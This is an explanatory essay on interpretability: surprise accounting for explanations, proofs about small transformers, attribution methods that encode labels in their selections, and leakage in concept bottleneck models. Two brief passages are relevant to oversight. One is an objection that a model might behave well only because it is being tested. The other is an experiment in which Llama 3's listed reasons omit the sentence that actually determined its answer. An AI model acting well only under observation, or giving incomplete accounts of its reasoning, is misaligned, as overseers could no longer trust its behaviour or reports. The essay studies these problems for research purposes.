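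How much the pattern helps depends on the gates. Opposite inputs give opposite outputs if one gate is AND and its counterpart is OR. If both gates are the same type, their outputs agree about half the time, as unrelated values would. The reader hasn't noticed any pattern in the gates yet, so both cases are equally likely, and the correlation between the halves shrinks by half at each layer, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125. The two inputs to the final OR gate are then both FALSE about 22 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. This saves 15.08 bits, barely more than the pattern itself requires.

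The last explanation adds that every AND gate in the top half has an OR gate as its counterpart, and every OR gate has an AND gate. This adds seven facts, or seven bits. The outputs of the two halves are then always opposite, because "A and B" is false exactly when "not A, or not B" is true. One input to the final OR gate is therefore always TRUE, which leaves no surprise about its output.

These seven bits save 91, but only because the reader already knows the pattern of NOT gates. Someone who dropped that pattern because it saved only a twelfth of a bit would never have found the full explanation.

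Hilton knows there is nothing more to find, barring a coincidence, because he built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it in negated form and joining the two with an OR gate. If somebody picked all the gates and NOTs at random, the structure in the last row would turn up about once in 2²³ (8.4 million) circuits. More generally, he suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with how much selection went into producing the behavior. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

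### Why "it always outputs TRUE" is not enough

A reader of Hilton's proposal asked how it differed from choosing the model with the shortest description. ARC replied that the two methods share a basic idea but apply it to different problems. If the data are the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE, the shortest model is a circuit that ignores its inputs and outputs TRUE (or "x₁ or not x₁", if it must consist of gates). This model predicts every output, but it is unrelated to the gates in Hilton's circuit and cannot explain why *that* circuit outputs TRUE. In surprise accounting, the circuit is given, and we look for facts about it that make its behavior less surprising.

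Someone could still offer "this circuit always outputs TRUE" as a fact about the circuit. The sentence is short, but surprise accounting scores a fact by how unlikely it is, not its length. To a reader who has noticed nothing else about the circuit, 256 TRUE outputs are a 256-bit coincidence, so the total surprise is the same as with no explanation. This improves on the stolen-diamond game, where "the diamond ceased to exist" won because it was short.

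A lookup table of the outputs also takes 256 bits and saves 256, so its total is 233 bits higher than the last explanation's. But Hilton does not rule out lookup tables altogether. If a neural network has memorized some facts, he considers a list of them good enough unless another explanation has a lower total, as one based on how the network generalizes might. His view seems right for the networks that memorized randomly labeled photographs.

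The bit count can still mislead if the reader contains the outcome. Suppose the reader is a program that can either treat the outputs as random or run the circuit on every input and report the results. Choosing the second option takes one bit and leaves no surprise, so the total is one bit. This is the same trick as writing the codebook after the coin tosses. A fair comparison must fix the reader in advance and limit what it may compute.

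### Proofs about a small neural network

The last explanation of the circuit is also a proof that it always outputs TRUE. ARC funded an experiment on whether proofs could also explain a neural network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had only one layer, and on average they were right 99.92 percent of the time.

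The researchers first worked out how the networks did it. A network gives each number a weight, called attention, and copies the numbers with the most weight to its output. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates.

They then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each uses a network's parameters to calculate a lower bound on the network's accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation.

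| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Analyze the network's parts separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of how attention works | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The first proof checks all 16.8 million inputs and is in effect a lookup table. The second takes about four million times fewer operations. It relies on a theorem that a network of this kind handles a list correctly if it handles certain simpler lists correctly, each with at most three different numbers. The third is another 16 times shorter because it uses the discovery that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. But the accuracy it guarantees is 25 percentage points lower, and some other proofs of about the same length guarantee only 0.0003 percent.

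Shorter proofs generally required a better understanding of the network. Among certain proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the researchers' description more closely. So a short proof with a strong guarantee is some evidence that its author understands the network.

The guarantees weaken because the description leaves out small, irregular parts of the network, and a proof has to allow for the worst way these could combine. Four grids of parameters together determine most of the attention. When Gross and colleagues simplified each grid separately, the worst possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate in practice, which would make the problem worse in larger networks.

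Hilton concludes that proof is too strict a standard for large networks and proposes *heuristic explanations* instead. These treat the parts of a system as unrelated until someone points out a connection. People reason this way when they assume the digits of π are random and estimate that one in ten is a zero. The second explanation of the circuit likewise treats the two inputs to the final gate as unrelated. Such an estimate can be revised, as when the estimated probability of TRUE rose from 75 percent to 78 and then to 100.

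Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same small networks. It roughly follows the second proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst. Its estimates came much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the guarantees did. But a heuristic explanation can be wrong. Adding a true fact can make an estimate worse, so someone who wants a particular answer could choose facts that lead to it.

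### The price of a fact, and outcomes nobody has checked

Another reader asked why noticing the OR gate takes only one bit. ARC answered that the number of bits depends on a somewhat arbitrary *reference class*, the set of circuits that might have been there instead. In Hilton's class, every gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and every wire is as likely as not to have a NOT gate.

The bit counts depend on the choice of class. There are 16 possible kinds of gate with two inputs. If all of them were equally likely, identifying a gate would take four bits, and the full explanation of the circuit would take 47 bits instead of 23, still far below 256. But the choice of class can change the result of a close comparison. If only one wire in four had a NOT gate, specifying the pattern of NOT gates would take about 16 bits instead of 15, which is more than the pattern saves. ARC acknowledged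 that the arbitrariness of this choice stands in the way of a formal theory, and that a paper it was preparing on the subject would not resolve it. Description length has the same problem because it depends on the choice of language.

Another objection was that Hilton already knew the outcome, since anyone can test 256 inputs. In practice, people want to know whether an AI system will ever do something dangerous, but they cannot test every input. ARC's reply was to explain the results on a sample of inputs and then see what the explanation implies about the rest.

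After 20 tests, all TRUE, the OR gate alone totals about 9 bits and the full explanation still totals 23, so the OR gate is the better explanation by this accounting. From the 54th test on, the full explanation has the lower total. At that point, it implies that the circuit will output TRUE for the 202 inputs not yet tested.

### From circuits to trained networks

A large neural network has too many parts for anyone to compare by eye, so ARC wants a computer to search for explanations. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) suggests that an explanation could be a statistical model of the network's *activations*, the numbers that represent its internal state as it runs. Training would reward the statistical model for being consistent from one layer to the next and for explaining the behavior in question.

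ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) made the goal more concrete. A program called an estimator receives a network's parameters and an explanation of them, and estimates the network's average output. Its estimate should be at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs for the same computing time. But the estimator must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If the network outputs 1 on all of a hundred tested inputs, the estimator must not conclude that it always outputs 1 unless the explanation gives a reason.

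ARC points out that the first version of this goal had a flaw. The explanation could simply state the average, and the estimator could repeat it. ARC had limited the explanation to roughly the size of the network, but a single number easily fits within that limit. The solution was to require one explanation to work for many questions about the network, chosen at random and not known when the explanation is written. A list of all the answers would then be too long.

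David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that the plan can succeed. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he points out that some of what a language model does has no explanation inside the model. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and an explanation has to include this as a brute fact. But if brute facts are allowed, "the model behaves well whenever we test it" might count as one too, and we would then miss a model that behaves well only because it is being tested.

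ARC replied in 2026 that no sharp line is necessary, because explanations should use the simplest facts available. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact about the training text. That a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so an explanation that derives it from simpler facts should be better than one that assumes it. ARC also accepted that some facts have no shorter explanation, such as the values of a randomly chosen function. This is the same answer Hilton gave about lookup tables. The answer is reasonable in principle, but nobody has yet shown that it works on a trained language model.

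The main success so far is with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for estimating the average output of simple networks with random parameters without running them. In some cases, it matches the accuracy of random testing with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The estimator needs no explanation for these networks because they have no learned structure. It would probably need one for trained networks, and a researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that the group did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate.

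Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC that year, gives it about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is very likely that the behavior of neural networks has good explanations. He thinks there is a less than even chance that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

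## Selected inputs that reveal the label by being selected

Many people who use a neural network want a simpler kind of explanation than ARC does, one that shows which parts of the input mattered for a particular answer. *Feature attribution* methods pick out a few inputs, such as words in a review or pixels in an image. A common test is whether a reader who sees only those inputs can predict the *label*, the correct answer recorded in the data.

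*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) describes an explainer that passes this test without explaining anything. The task is to tell bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. The explainer examines the patient's full record, including symptoms and lab results. If pneumonia is likely, it shows the patient's height, and otherwise it shows the patient's hair color. Neither fact is relevant to pneumonia, but a reader who has seen enough cases can tell from which fact is shown whether a new patient has pneumonia, as accurately as if they had the full record. The patient's actual height or hair color doesn't matter. The friend who signaled a coin toss by choosing between a card about rain and a card about wind used the same trick.

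### One pixel per digit

The pneumonia example is invented, but programs have learned to do the same thing. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train two networks together. A *selector* picks some of the inputs, and a *predictor* tries to predict the label from them, with the other inputs blanked out. They applied one such method, L2X, to a standard collection of handwritten digits and let it pick a single pixel from each image. The predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0 percent of the time.

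The shade of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits, and the selected pixels were black background. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the pixel's position. The predictor had learned to read the digit from that position because the two networks trained together.

An explanation consisting of a single pixel can be enough to reveal the label. Each image has 784 pixels, so the choice of one can carry log₂ 784, or 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3. Many of these methods also penalize the selector for every input it picks, which worsens the problem. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the inputs fully determine the label, and there are at least as many inputs as possible labels, the solution that scores best under such a penalty never selects more than one input. Even an empty selection can be a signal, and one method in their experiments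 marked some 1s and 7s by selecting few pixels or none.

A tighter limit would not solve this. A diagnosis of either pneumonia or a cold is a single bit, so a choice between two inputs is enough to reveal it. To keep the selection from carrying that bit, the explainer would have to show the same inputs for every patient.

Size limits worked better for the coin tosses because one hypothesis had to cover forty results. Here each image gets its own explanation. Over 10,000 images, the positions of the selected pixels can carry about 96,000 bits, and the labels need only 33,000, so the explanations together could contain a lookup table of the labels. A size limit on each explanation fails whenever each outcome takes few bits to state, as it did with the stolen diamond.

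### A reader who never learned the code

Jethani and colleagues kept the predictor from learning the selector's code by training it separately. Their evaluation method, EVAL-X, trains a new predictor on images in which each pixel has an even chance of being hidden. Because the hiding is random, the pattern of hidden pixels carries no information about the digit, so the predictor can learn only from the visible values. This predictor was 11.4 percent accurate on the pixels L2X selected, about the same as guessing. For INVASE, another method that trains its two networks together, accuracy fell from 93.1 to 50.3 percent.

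They also built an explanation method, REAL-X, which trains its selector with a predictor of this kind. The selector gains nothing by using a code, because the predictor isn't trained to decode it. On the digits, REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8 percent with its own predictor and 86.7 percent under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the next best method's was 2.29.

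### What counts as encoding

An explanation can leave out an important input even when the inputs it shows are relevant. One example in the 2021 paper concerns patients with chest pain and troponin, a substance in the blood that indicates heart injury. If a patient's troponin is abnormal, images of the heart help predict whether the patient will die, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explainer could show whichever image matters and leave out troponin, even though the troponin result determined which image it showed.

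Puli and colleagues give a definition that covers this case as well as the pixel and the patient's height. Let v be a set of inputs, x_v their values, and y the label. Let E_v be 1 if the explainer selected exactly that set, and 0 if it did not. The explanation is *encoding* if, for some selections and values that actually occur,

P(y given x_v and E_v = 1) ≠ P(y given x_v)

The label and which inputs the explainer selects are statistically dependent, even given the values of those inputs. For example, learning that the explainer selected a patient's height raises the probability of pneumonia, even though the height itself does not change it.

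An explainer that always shows the same inputs, or chooses them at random, cannot encode the label in its choice. An explainer whose choice depends on the label also avoids encoding it if the values shown are enough to work out why those inputs were chosen.

The paper illustrates the definition with three bits, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label has a 90 percent chance of equaling a if c is 1, and the same chance of equaling b if c is 0. The bit c corresponds to troponin. The explainer shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c.

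1. A reader who knows how the explainer chooses can predict that the label equals the bit shown, and will be right 90 percent of the time.
2. Suppose the reader sees only that a is 1, and does not know why the explainer showed it. Half the time c is 1, and the label is 1 with probability 0.9.
3. The other half of the time c is 0. The label then depends on b, so it is 1 with probability 0.5.
4. The average of 0.9 and 0.5 is 0.7, so the value of a alone predicts the label only 70 percent of the time.

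The gap between 90 and 70 percent comes from the selection. An explainer that showed c along with the relevant bit would give the reader 90 percent accuracy from the values alone.

Leaving out c can mislead people even if they never learn the code. They may conclude that c is irrelevant because no explanation mentions it. They may also see the explainer switch from a to b while both bits stay the same, and have no way to find out why.

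### Four ways to score an explanation

Puli and colleagues used this definition to compare methods of evaluating explanations on two criteria. A method has *weak detection* if no explanation that encodes can get the best possible score. It has *strong detection* if it scores every explanation that encodes below every explanation that does not.

Two existing methods, ROAR and FRESH, fail both tests. As the paper describes them, they remove the selected inputs and measure how well a model can predict the label from the rest. An explanation gets the best possible score if the model does no better than chance. In the three-bit example, the explainer selects a when c is 1, leaving b and c. These don't help the model because the label then depends only on a, so the encoding explanation gets the best score.

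EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one, because it can rank an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one. Its score is the average natural logarithm of the probability that its predictor gives to the correct label. A perfect score is 0, and assigning a probability of one half to each of two equally common labels scores −0.69. In the three-bit example, the encoding explanation scores −0.44, because the predictor gives a probability of 0.7 to the label that matches the bit shown, and that label is correct 90 percent of the time. An explainer that always shows c does not encode, but it scores only −0.69 because c alone does not help predict the label.

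The new method, STRIPE-X, starts from the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information that the selection gives about the label, beyond the selected values)

The second factor is zero for an explanation that does not encode. For the encoding explanation in the three-bit example, it is about 0.10, so with α set to 20, as in the paper's experiments, the penalty is about 2.0 and the score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5. Puli and colleagues proved that with a large enough α, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. A non-encoding explanation never scores below the level of guessing (−0.69), so a lower score is a warning sign of encoding.

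They tried three of the methods on pictures made of four patches. The two patches on the left showed a color, and each of the two on the right showed a cat or a dog. If the color was blue, the label was the animal at the upper right, and if it was red, the animal at the lower right. Higher scores are better in every column:

| What the explainer shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
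| The color and the animal that sets the label | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the animal at the lower right | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Whichever patch best supports the answer | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The animal that sets the label, without the color | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gives two of the encoding explanations the same score as the best explanation. EVAL-X ranks the best explanation first but scores two encoding explanations above the one in the second row, which does not encode. STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below −0.69.

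The last row barely passes that threshold. Its penalty was 0.46, so with α at 10 instead of 20 the score would have been −0.64, and the test would have missed it. The ranking is also debatable. Under strong detection, an explainer that always shows a patient's hair color must rank above one that shows the right medical image but leaves out troponin, although most doctors would prefer the image. STRIPE-X seems more useful for flagging a problem than for choosing the best explanation.

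### When a size limit causes the encoding

Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X could still encode, although it was meant to prevent encoding. They ran it on the same pictures and let it select one patch. On every picture, it selected the animal that set the label and left out the color, as in the last row of the table.

The one-patch limit made this almost inevitable. A complete explanation needs two patches, the color and the animal. The color alone does not predict the label, so the animal is the better single patch under EVAL-X, and the color determines which animal that is. The limit failed to keep the label out of the explanation, and it also forced REAL-X to leave out the color, which would have explained its choice.

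Language models can do something similar without any such limit. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." A second sentence either marked the end of the review or was an instruction to swap the two adjectives. The model had to decide what the reviewer thought of the movie and list the words that had mattered, including every word it had used to make that selection.

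In more than 70 percent of cases, Llama 3 listed the adjective that described the movie but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective did. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. Llama 3 is several generations old, so this is better evidence that a language model's explanations can encode than of how often current models' explanations do.

### Explanations computed with the label in view

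The explainers described so far work from the inputs alone. Some popular methods, including SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, also require a label to explain, and they can give different explanations for different labels. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) showed that when the user gives such a method the correct label, it can favor the evidence for that label and leave out the evidence against it.

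Suppose a doctor has two independent clues about a yes-or-no diagnosis, each right 70 percent of the time. The clues disagree in 42 percent of cases, and the doctor then has to guess, so using both is still only 70 percent accurate. An explainer that knows the diagnosis can show a reader whichever clue is right. Both clues are wrong in only 9 percent of cases, so a reader who trusts the clue shown will be right 91 percent of the time. One clue now seems to predict the diagnosis better than both together, but only because the explainer used the diagnosis to choose which clue to show.

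The paper's example is a patient with a 55 percent chance of returning to the hospital, whose notes include the phrase "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out the word "denies", the patient may appear to have an 80 percent chance. EVAL-X does not protect against this, because the selected values are misleading even without a code.

One solution is to explain the label that the model predicts instead of the correct one. The explainer then uses only information that can be computed from the inputs, and Jethani and colleagues proved that on average the selected inputs cannot predict the correct label better than the full set. But the predicted label can still look too certain. If a model gives a patient a 52 percent chance of dying, a doctor who reads only the highlighted notes may see all the bad signs and none of the good ones. Jethani and colleagues recommend methods that try to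 preserve the probabilities of all the labels, so that the highlighted notes still suggest a 52 percent risk.

### What later work has added

The problem extends beyond a few early methods. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a selector can create a false pattern in data that contain none. In one review that was positive about a beer's appearance, the selector chose a single period as the reason. A period does not indicate approval, but if the selector picks periods only from positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat them as a sign of approval. The paper says that this example was chosen because it was striking.

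In one experiment, a predictor trained on a randomly selected tenth of each review reached about 95 percent accuracy on the training reviews but did much worse on new ones. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58 percent on the same training fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence of the label. The first predictor may have memorized the labels, as image networks did when trained on random labels, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that the selection encoded the label.

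Their other test is more convincing. They trained an attacker to find fragments of a review that would make the predictor give the wrong label, such as a period from a negative review. The attacker succeeded very often against the ordinary method. They then taught the predictor to treat the attacker's fragments as uninformative, and the success rate fell to about 50 percent. The selections also came closer to the passages people had marked as relevant.

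Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, studied inputs like troponin, which they call *switch features*. Their example is a café whose profits depend on hot chocolate in cold weather and on iced drinks in warm weather. A selector can leave out the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means a warm day. They proved that the usual training objective can reward this. If warm and cold days are equally common, a selector can hide the temperature on at least half of days without losing accuracy. In their experiments, INVASE identified the switch feature as important only about 51 percent of the time, close to that prediction.

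The paper's own method replaces each hidden input with a random value drawn from the data instead of a blank. This makes it hard for a predictor to distinguish, for example, a real temperature of 12 degrees from a random one. The method found the switch feature at a median rate of 100 percent. A random value could still be recognizable if it did not fit the other inputs, but the rate stayed above 99 percent even when the inputs were strongly correlated.

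REAL-X also found the switch feature every time in these tests, and Ellinson and colleagues credit it with avoiding leakage. Puli and colleagues had found that it encoded, but their tests let it select only one input, while the 2026 tests let it select as many as it needed. Its safeguard appears to work as long as it isn't forced to leave out an essential input.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) replace the trained reader with a procedure that looks up the effect the explanation gives for each input and adds the effects together. The procedure learns only an overall average, so it cannot learn a code.

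They also point out that SHAP contributions can reveal the outcome through their total. SHAP gives each input a positive or negative contribution, and the contributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. If the output is 0.8 and the average is 0.5, the contributions must total 0.3, whether age contributes 0.3 and blood pressure nothing, or age contributes −0.7 and blood pressure 1.0. A reader that uses only the totals from similar cases can therefore predict well from made-up contributions with the correct total.

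Adding up separate effects misses inputs that matter only in combination. In the three-bit example, c has no effect of its own, so this reader would give an explanation no credit for including it. As for size, Selbæk and Hammer found that two established measures, which give higher scores to explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, ranked deliberately damaged explanations above intact ones.

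### Errors in the judge, and what is being explained

EVAL-X and STRIPE-X depend on trained models, and Puli and colleagues warn that errors in these models can distort the scores. In one of their examples, two of the inputs are pure noise, but a badly trained predictor always predicts yes when given the first and no when given the second. An explainer can then encode the label in its selection, by showing the first input for every yes and the second for every no, and get a perfect EVAL-X score.

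They also point out that researchers often don't specify whether they are explaining the data or a model. An explanation of the data should identify the inputs that predict the correct labels, while an explanation of a model should identify the inputs that predict the model's answers, including the wrong ones. The two can differ a great deal if the model has learned a shortcut.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, gave networks such a shortcut. They trained them to tell dogs from cats, using pictures with a faint watermark on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats. They trained other networks on pictures where the watermark was equally common on both animals, or absent. The first group clearly relied on the watermark, because they did much worse on pictures where it no longer indicated a dog. A good explanation of those networks should therefore highlight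 the watermark more than an explanation of the others does.

Five popular attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three groups. Whether a test picture had a watermark accounted for more than 45 percent of the variation in the importance they gave to that area. Whether the watermark had been a clue in training accounted for at most 3 percent. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all. These explanations have the opposite fault to encoding, because they contain too little information about the network's behavior to show whether it relied on the watermark.

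Even an accurate selection of inputs may explain little. Puli and colleagues imagine asking a model who won a skiing event three years after an athlete's debut in 2021. Highlighting "3 years after" and "2021" does not show how the model reached its answer. A sentence stating that the event was in 2024 would be more helpful. But written reasons can also encode the answer, and so can scores for concepts that people understand.

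## Concept scores that carry more than the concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* explains its predictions in terms that people already use. To identify a bird in a photograph, one neural network, the concept predictor, scores the image on a fixed list of concepts such as black wings or a hooked beak. A second network, the label predictor, then predicts the species from those scores alone.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried this on 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 concepts. One attraction is that a person can correct the model. If the concept predictor has mistaken a shadow for a black wing, a birdwatcher can change that score, and the label predictor will work out the species again. They compared three ways to train the two networks:

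- **Independent:** The label predictor learns from the true concepts, as people recorded them. It meets the concept predictor's scores only when the model is in use.
- **Sequential:** The concept predictor learns first, and the label predictor then learns from its scores.
- **Joint:** Both learn at once, and training minimizes a weighted sum of their errors about concepts and species.

Independent and sequential models got the species wrong about 24 percent of the time, joint models 20 percent, and an ordinary network with no concepts 17.5 percent. The joint models also got about 97 percent of the concepts right, slightly more than the independent and sequential models, so joint training seemed to improve accuracy without harming the explanation.

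### What a score can hide

A concept predictor usually outputs a number such as 0.83, not a yes or no. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate the danger with cats and dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so correct yes-or-no answers about these concepts can't tell them apart. But the concept predictor can score fur slightly above tail for every cat, and tail slightly above fur for every dog. A label predictor trained on these scores will learn to tell cats from dogs by comparing the two.

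This code barely worsens the concept predictions. If the best score for both concepts is 0.82, whichever animal is in the picture, using 0.83 and 0.81 instead adds about 0.001 bits of surprise per picture about the concepts but removes the full bit of surprise about whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Joint training therefore favors the code unless it weights concept errors roughly a thousand times more heavily than label errors, and a smaller difference between the scores would add even less surprise about the concepts. Naming one of 200 species takes only 7.6 bits, so a little hidden information is enough, as with the selected pixels.

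Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found signs of such leakage in models that grade arthritis from knee X-rays. The full models used ten concepts, such as bone spurs, but the researchers gave each test model only one. Predictions from the true value of one concept had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. Joint models with one concept had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten, so their single score must have contained much more than the concept it was named after. Sequential and independent models did about as well as predictions from the true concept, so Margeloiu and colleagues attributed the leakage to joint training.

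*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that sequential models can leak too, even when the concepts are useless. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always false. They trained the concept predictor first, without the odd/even labels. The label predictor should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

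The concept predictor was trained without any fours, but its scores still varied a little with the shape of the digit. The score for "is a four" was strongly correlated with the main way the images differ, and that difference alone is enough to tell odd from even 86 percent of the time. The general reason, according to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), is that soft scores preserve some of the structure of the original data. Training had not rewarded the concept predictor for encoding anything about odd and even, but the label predictor learned to use the traces of that information in the scores.

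Mahinpei and colleagues then tried concepts with no meaning at all. Each one divided the set of possible images in two at random, and the task was again to tell odd digits from even:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Even the yes-or-no values gave high accuracy, because the answers to a hundred arbitrary questions about an image reveal a lot about it. A model's high accuracy is therefore not evidence that its concepts are relevant to the label.

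### Rounding the scores to yes or no

The simplest remedy is a *hard* model, which passes only yes-or-no concepts to the label predictor. Both networks learn from the true concepts. When the model is in use, it draws many yes-or-no lists according to the concept predictor's probabilities and averages the resulting predictions. Havasi and colleagues compared hard and soft models on the bird photographs:

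| Model | Species correct | All 112 concepts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, weight of 0.1 on concepts | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Soft, joint, weight of 0.01 on concepts | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Hard, with dependence between concepts | 81.7% | 81.4% |

The model in the second row got at least one concept wrong in nearly every photograph, yet it usually named the right species. The hard model's species accuracy was about three percentage points below the best soft model's. Rounding itself may reduce accuracy by more than that, because the hard models also had a more flexible label predictor.

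Part of this loss of accuracy arises because an ordinary concept predictor treats concepts as unrelated. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal with either fur or scales, with equal probability. If the model draws the two answers separately, a quarter of its lists will include both fur and scales, and another quarter neither. Havasi and colleagues' *autoregressive* model avoids this by predicting the concepts in order, using its earlier answers to predict each new one. It recovered most of the lost accuracy but took about five times as long to train as a soft model.

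When the researchers replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the hard models became more accurate, and the autoregressive one did best. The accuracy of joint and sequential soft models fell quickly, because changing a score of 0.83 to 1 erases whatever else the score encoded.

The bird data exaggerate these gains, however. People labeled the concepts inconsistently, so Koh and colleagues, and later Havasi and colleagues, gave every bird of a species the same concepts by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, all of them count as having black wings. A "corrected" concept therefore describes the species, and may include the color of a belly that the photograph does not show. Supplying all 112 corrected concepts is almost the same as supplying the species. Because this information is in the annotations, rounding the scores cannot remove it. The X-ray data avoid this problem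 because their concepts describe individual X-rays.

A newer model accounts for dependence between concepts with less computation. The model in Park's *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) assigns each image probabilities of belonging to hidden classes, each of which represents a typical combination of concepts. In pictures of faces, for example, earrings and necklaces often appear together because both are part of a dressed-up look. If a user confirms the earrings, the model gives that class more weight and raises the probability of a necklace. A model with yes-or-no concepts need not be less accurate than a soft one. In Park's tests on birds, the new model named 72.4 percent of species correctly, compared with 67.3 percent for an ordinary hard model and 67.5 percent for a soft one.

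Park also tested for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and training the model again. The shuffled concepts mean nothing, so a model that depends on their meaning should do no better than chance. On a collection of images in 100 categories, the accuracy of Park's model and the ordinary hard model fell to chance, or 1 percent. A "label-free" model, which gets its soft scores from a program that matches pictures with text, was still 65 percent accurate, about the same as before the shuffle. On a collection with ten categories, correcting 50 concepts lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 87 to 78 percent, but raised that of Park's model from 88 to 90 percent.

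### A declared channel for everything else

Hard concepts cannot make up for a list that omits something important, so Havasi and colleagues add a *side channel*, a set of extra, unnamed yes-or-no answers that the model learns for itself. When they trained models on only part of the concept list, a hard model with a side channel was about as accurate as a leaky soft model. Corrections still worked, though on the bird data they helped less at first if the model had only one or two groups of named concepts.

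A user can also switch the side channel off to see the prediction from the named concepts alone. Comparing the predictions made with and without it gives a *completeness score*, the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts contain. A score of 1 means that the image adds no information about the label beyond what the named concepts provide.

The bird model's side channel had 100 unnamed answers, enough to identify the species. The channel shows how much of the prediction remains unexplained, but it doesn't explain that part. This is similar to Mauritsen and Roeckner's disclosure that they had tuned their climate model to past temperatures.

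Adding an unnamed slot to a soft model does not reliably keep other information out of its concept scores. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which each example had three independent numbers, and the label was yes if at least two were positive. The model had concepts for only the first two numbers. When those two have the same sign, they determine the label. Otherwise it depends on the third, so a predictor given only the two true concepts can be right at most 75 percent of the time. A joint model with two soft scores was right more than 90 percent of the time, so the scores must have contained information about the third number. When the researchers added an unnamed slot, it did not reliably take over the missing concept, and it sometimes contained information about the other two.

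### Measuring the leak

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the scores give about the label to a reader who already knows the true concepts:

leakage = H(y given c) − H(y given c and ĉ)

Here y is the label, c is the set of true concepts, and ĉ is the set of scores. H is the average surprise at the label. If cats and dogs are equally common, knowing that an animal has fur and a tail leaves one bit of surprise. Scores that reveal which animal it is leave none, so the leak is one bit. STRIPE-X's penalty for encoding measures much the same thing for selected inputs.

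Makonnen and colleagues estimate the leak by training one predictor on the true concepts and another on the concepts and scores together, then comparing their average surprise. In artificial data, the estimate generally fell as they reduced the real leak. But it depended on the type of predictor and was sometimes negative, which is impossible for a real leak.

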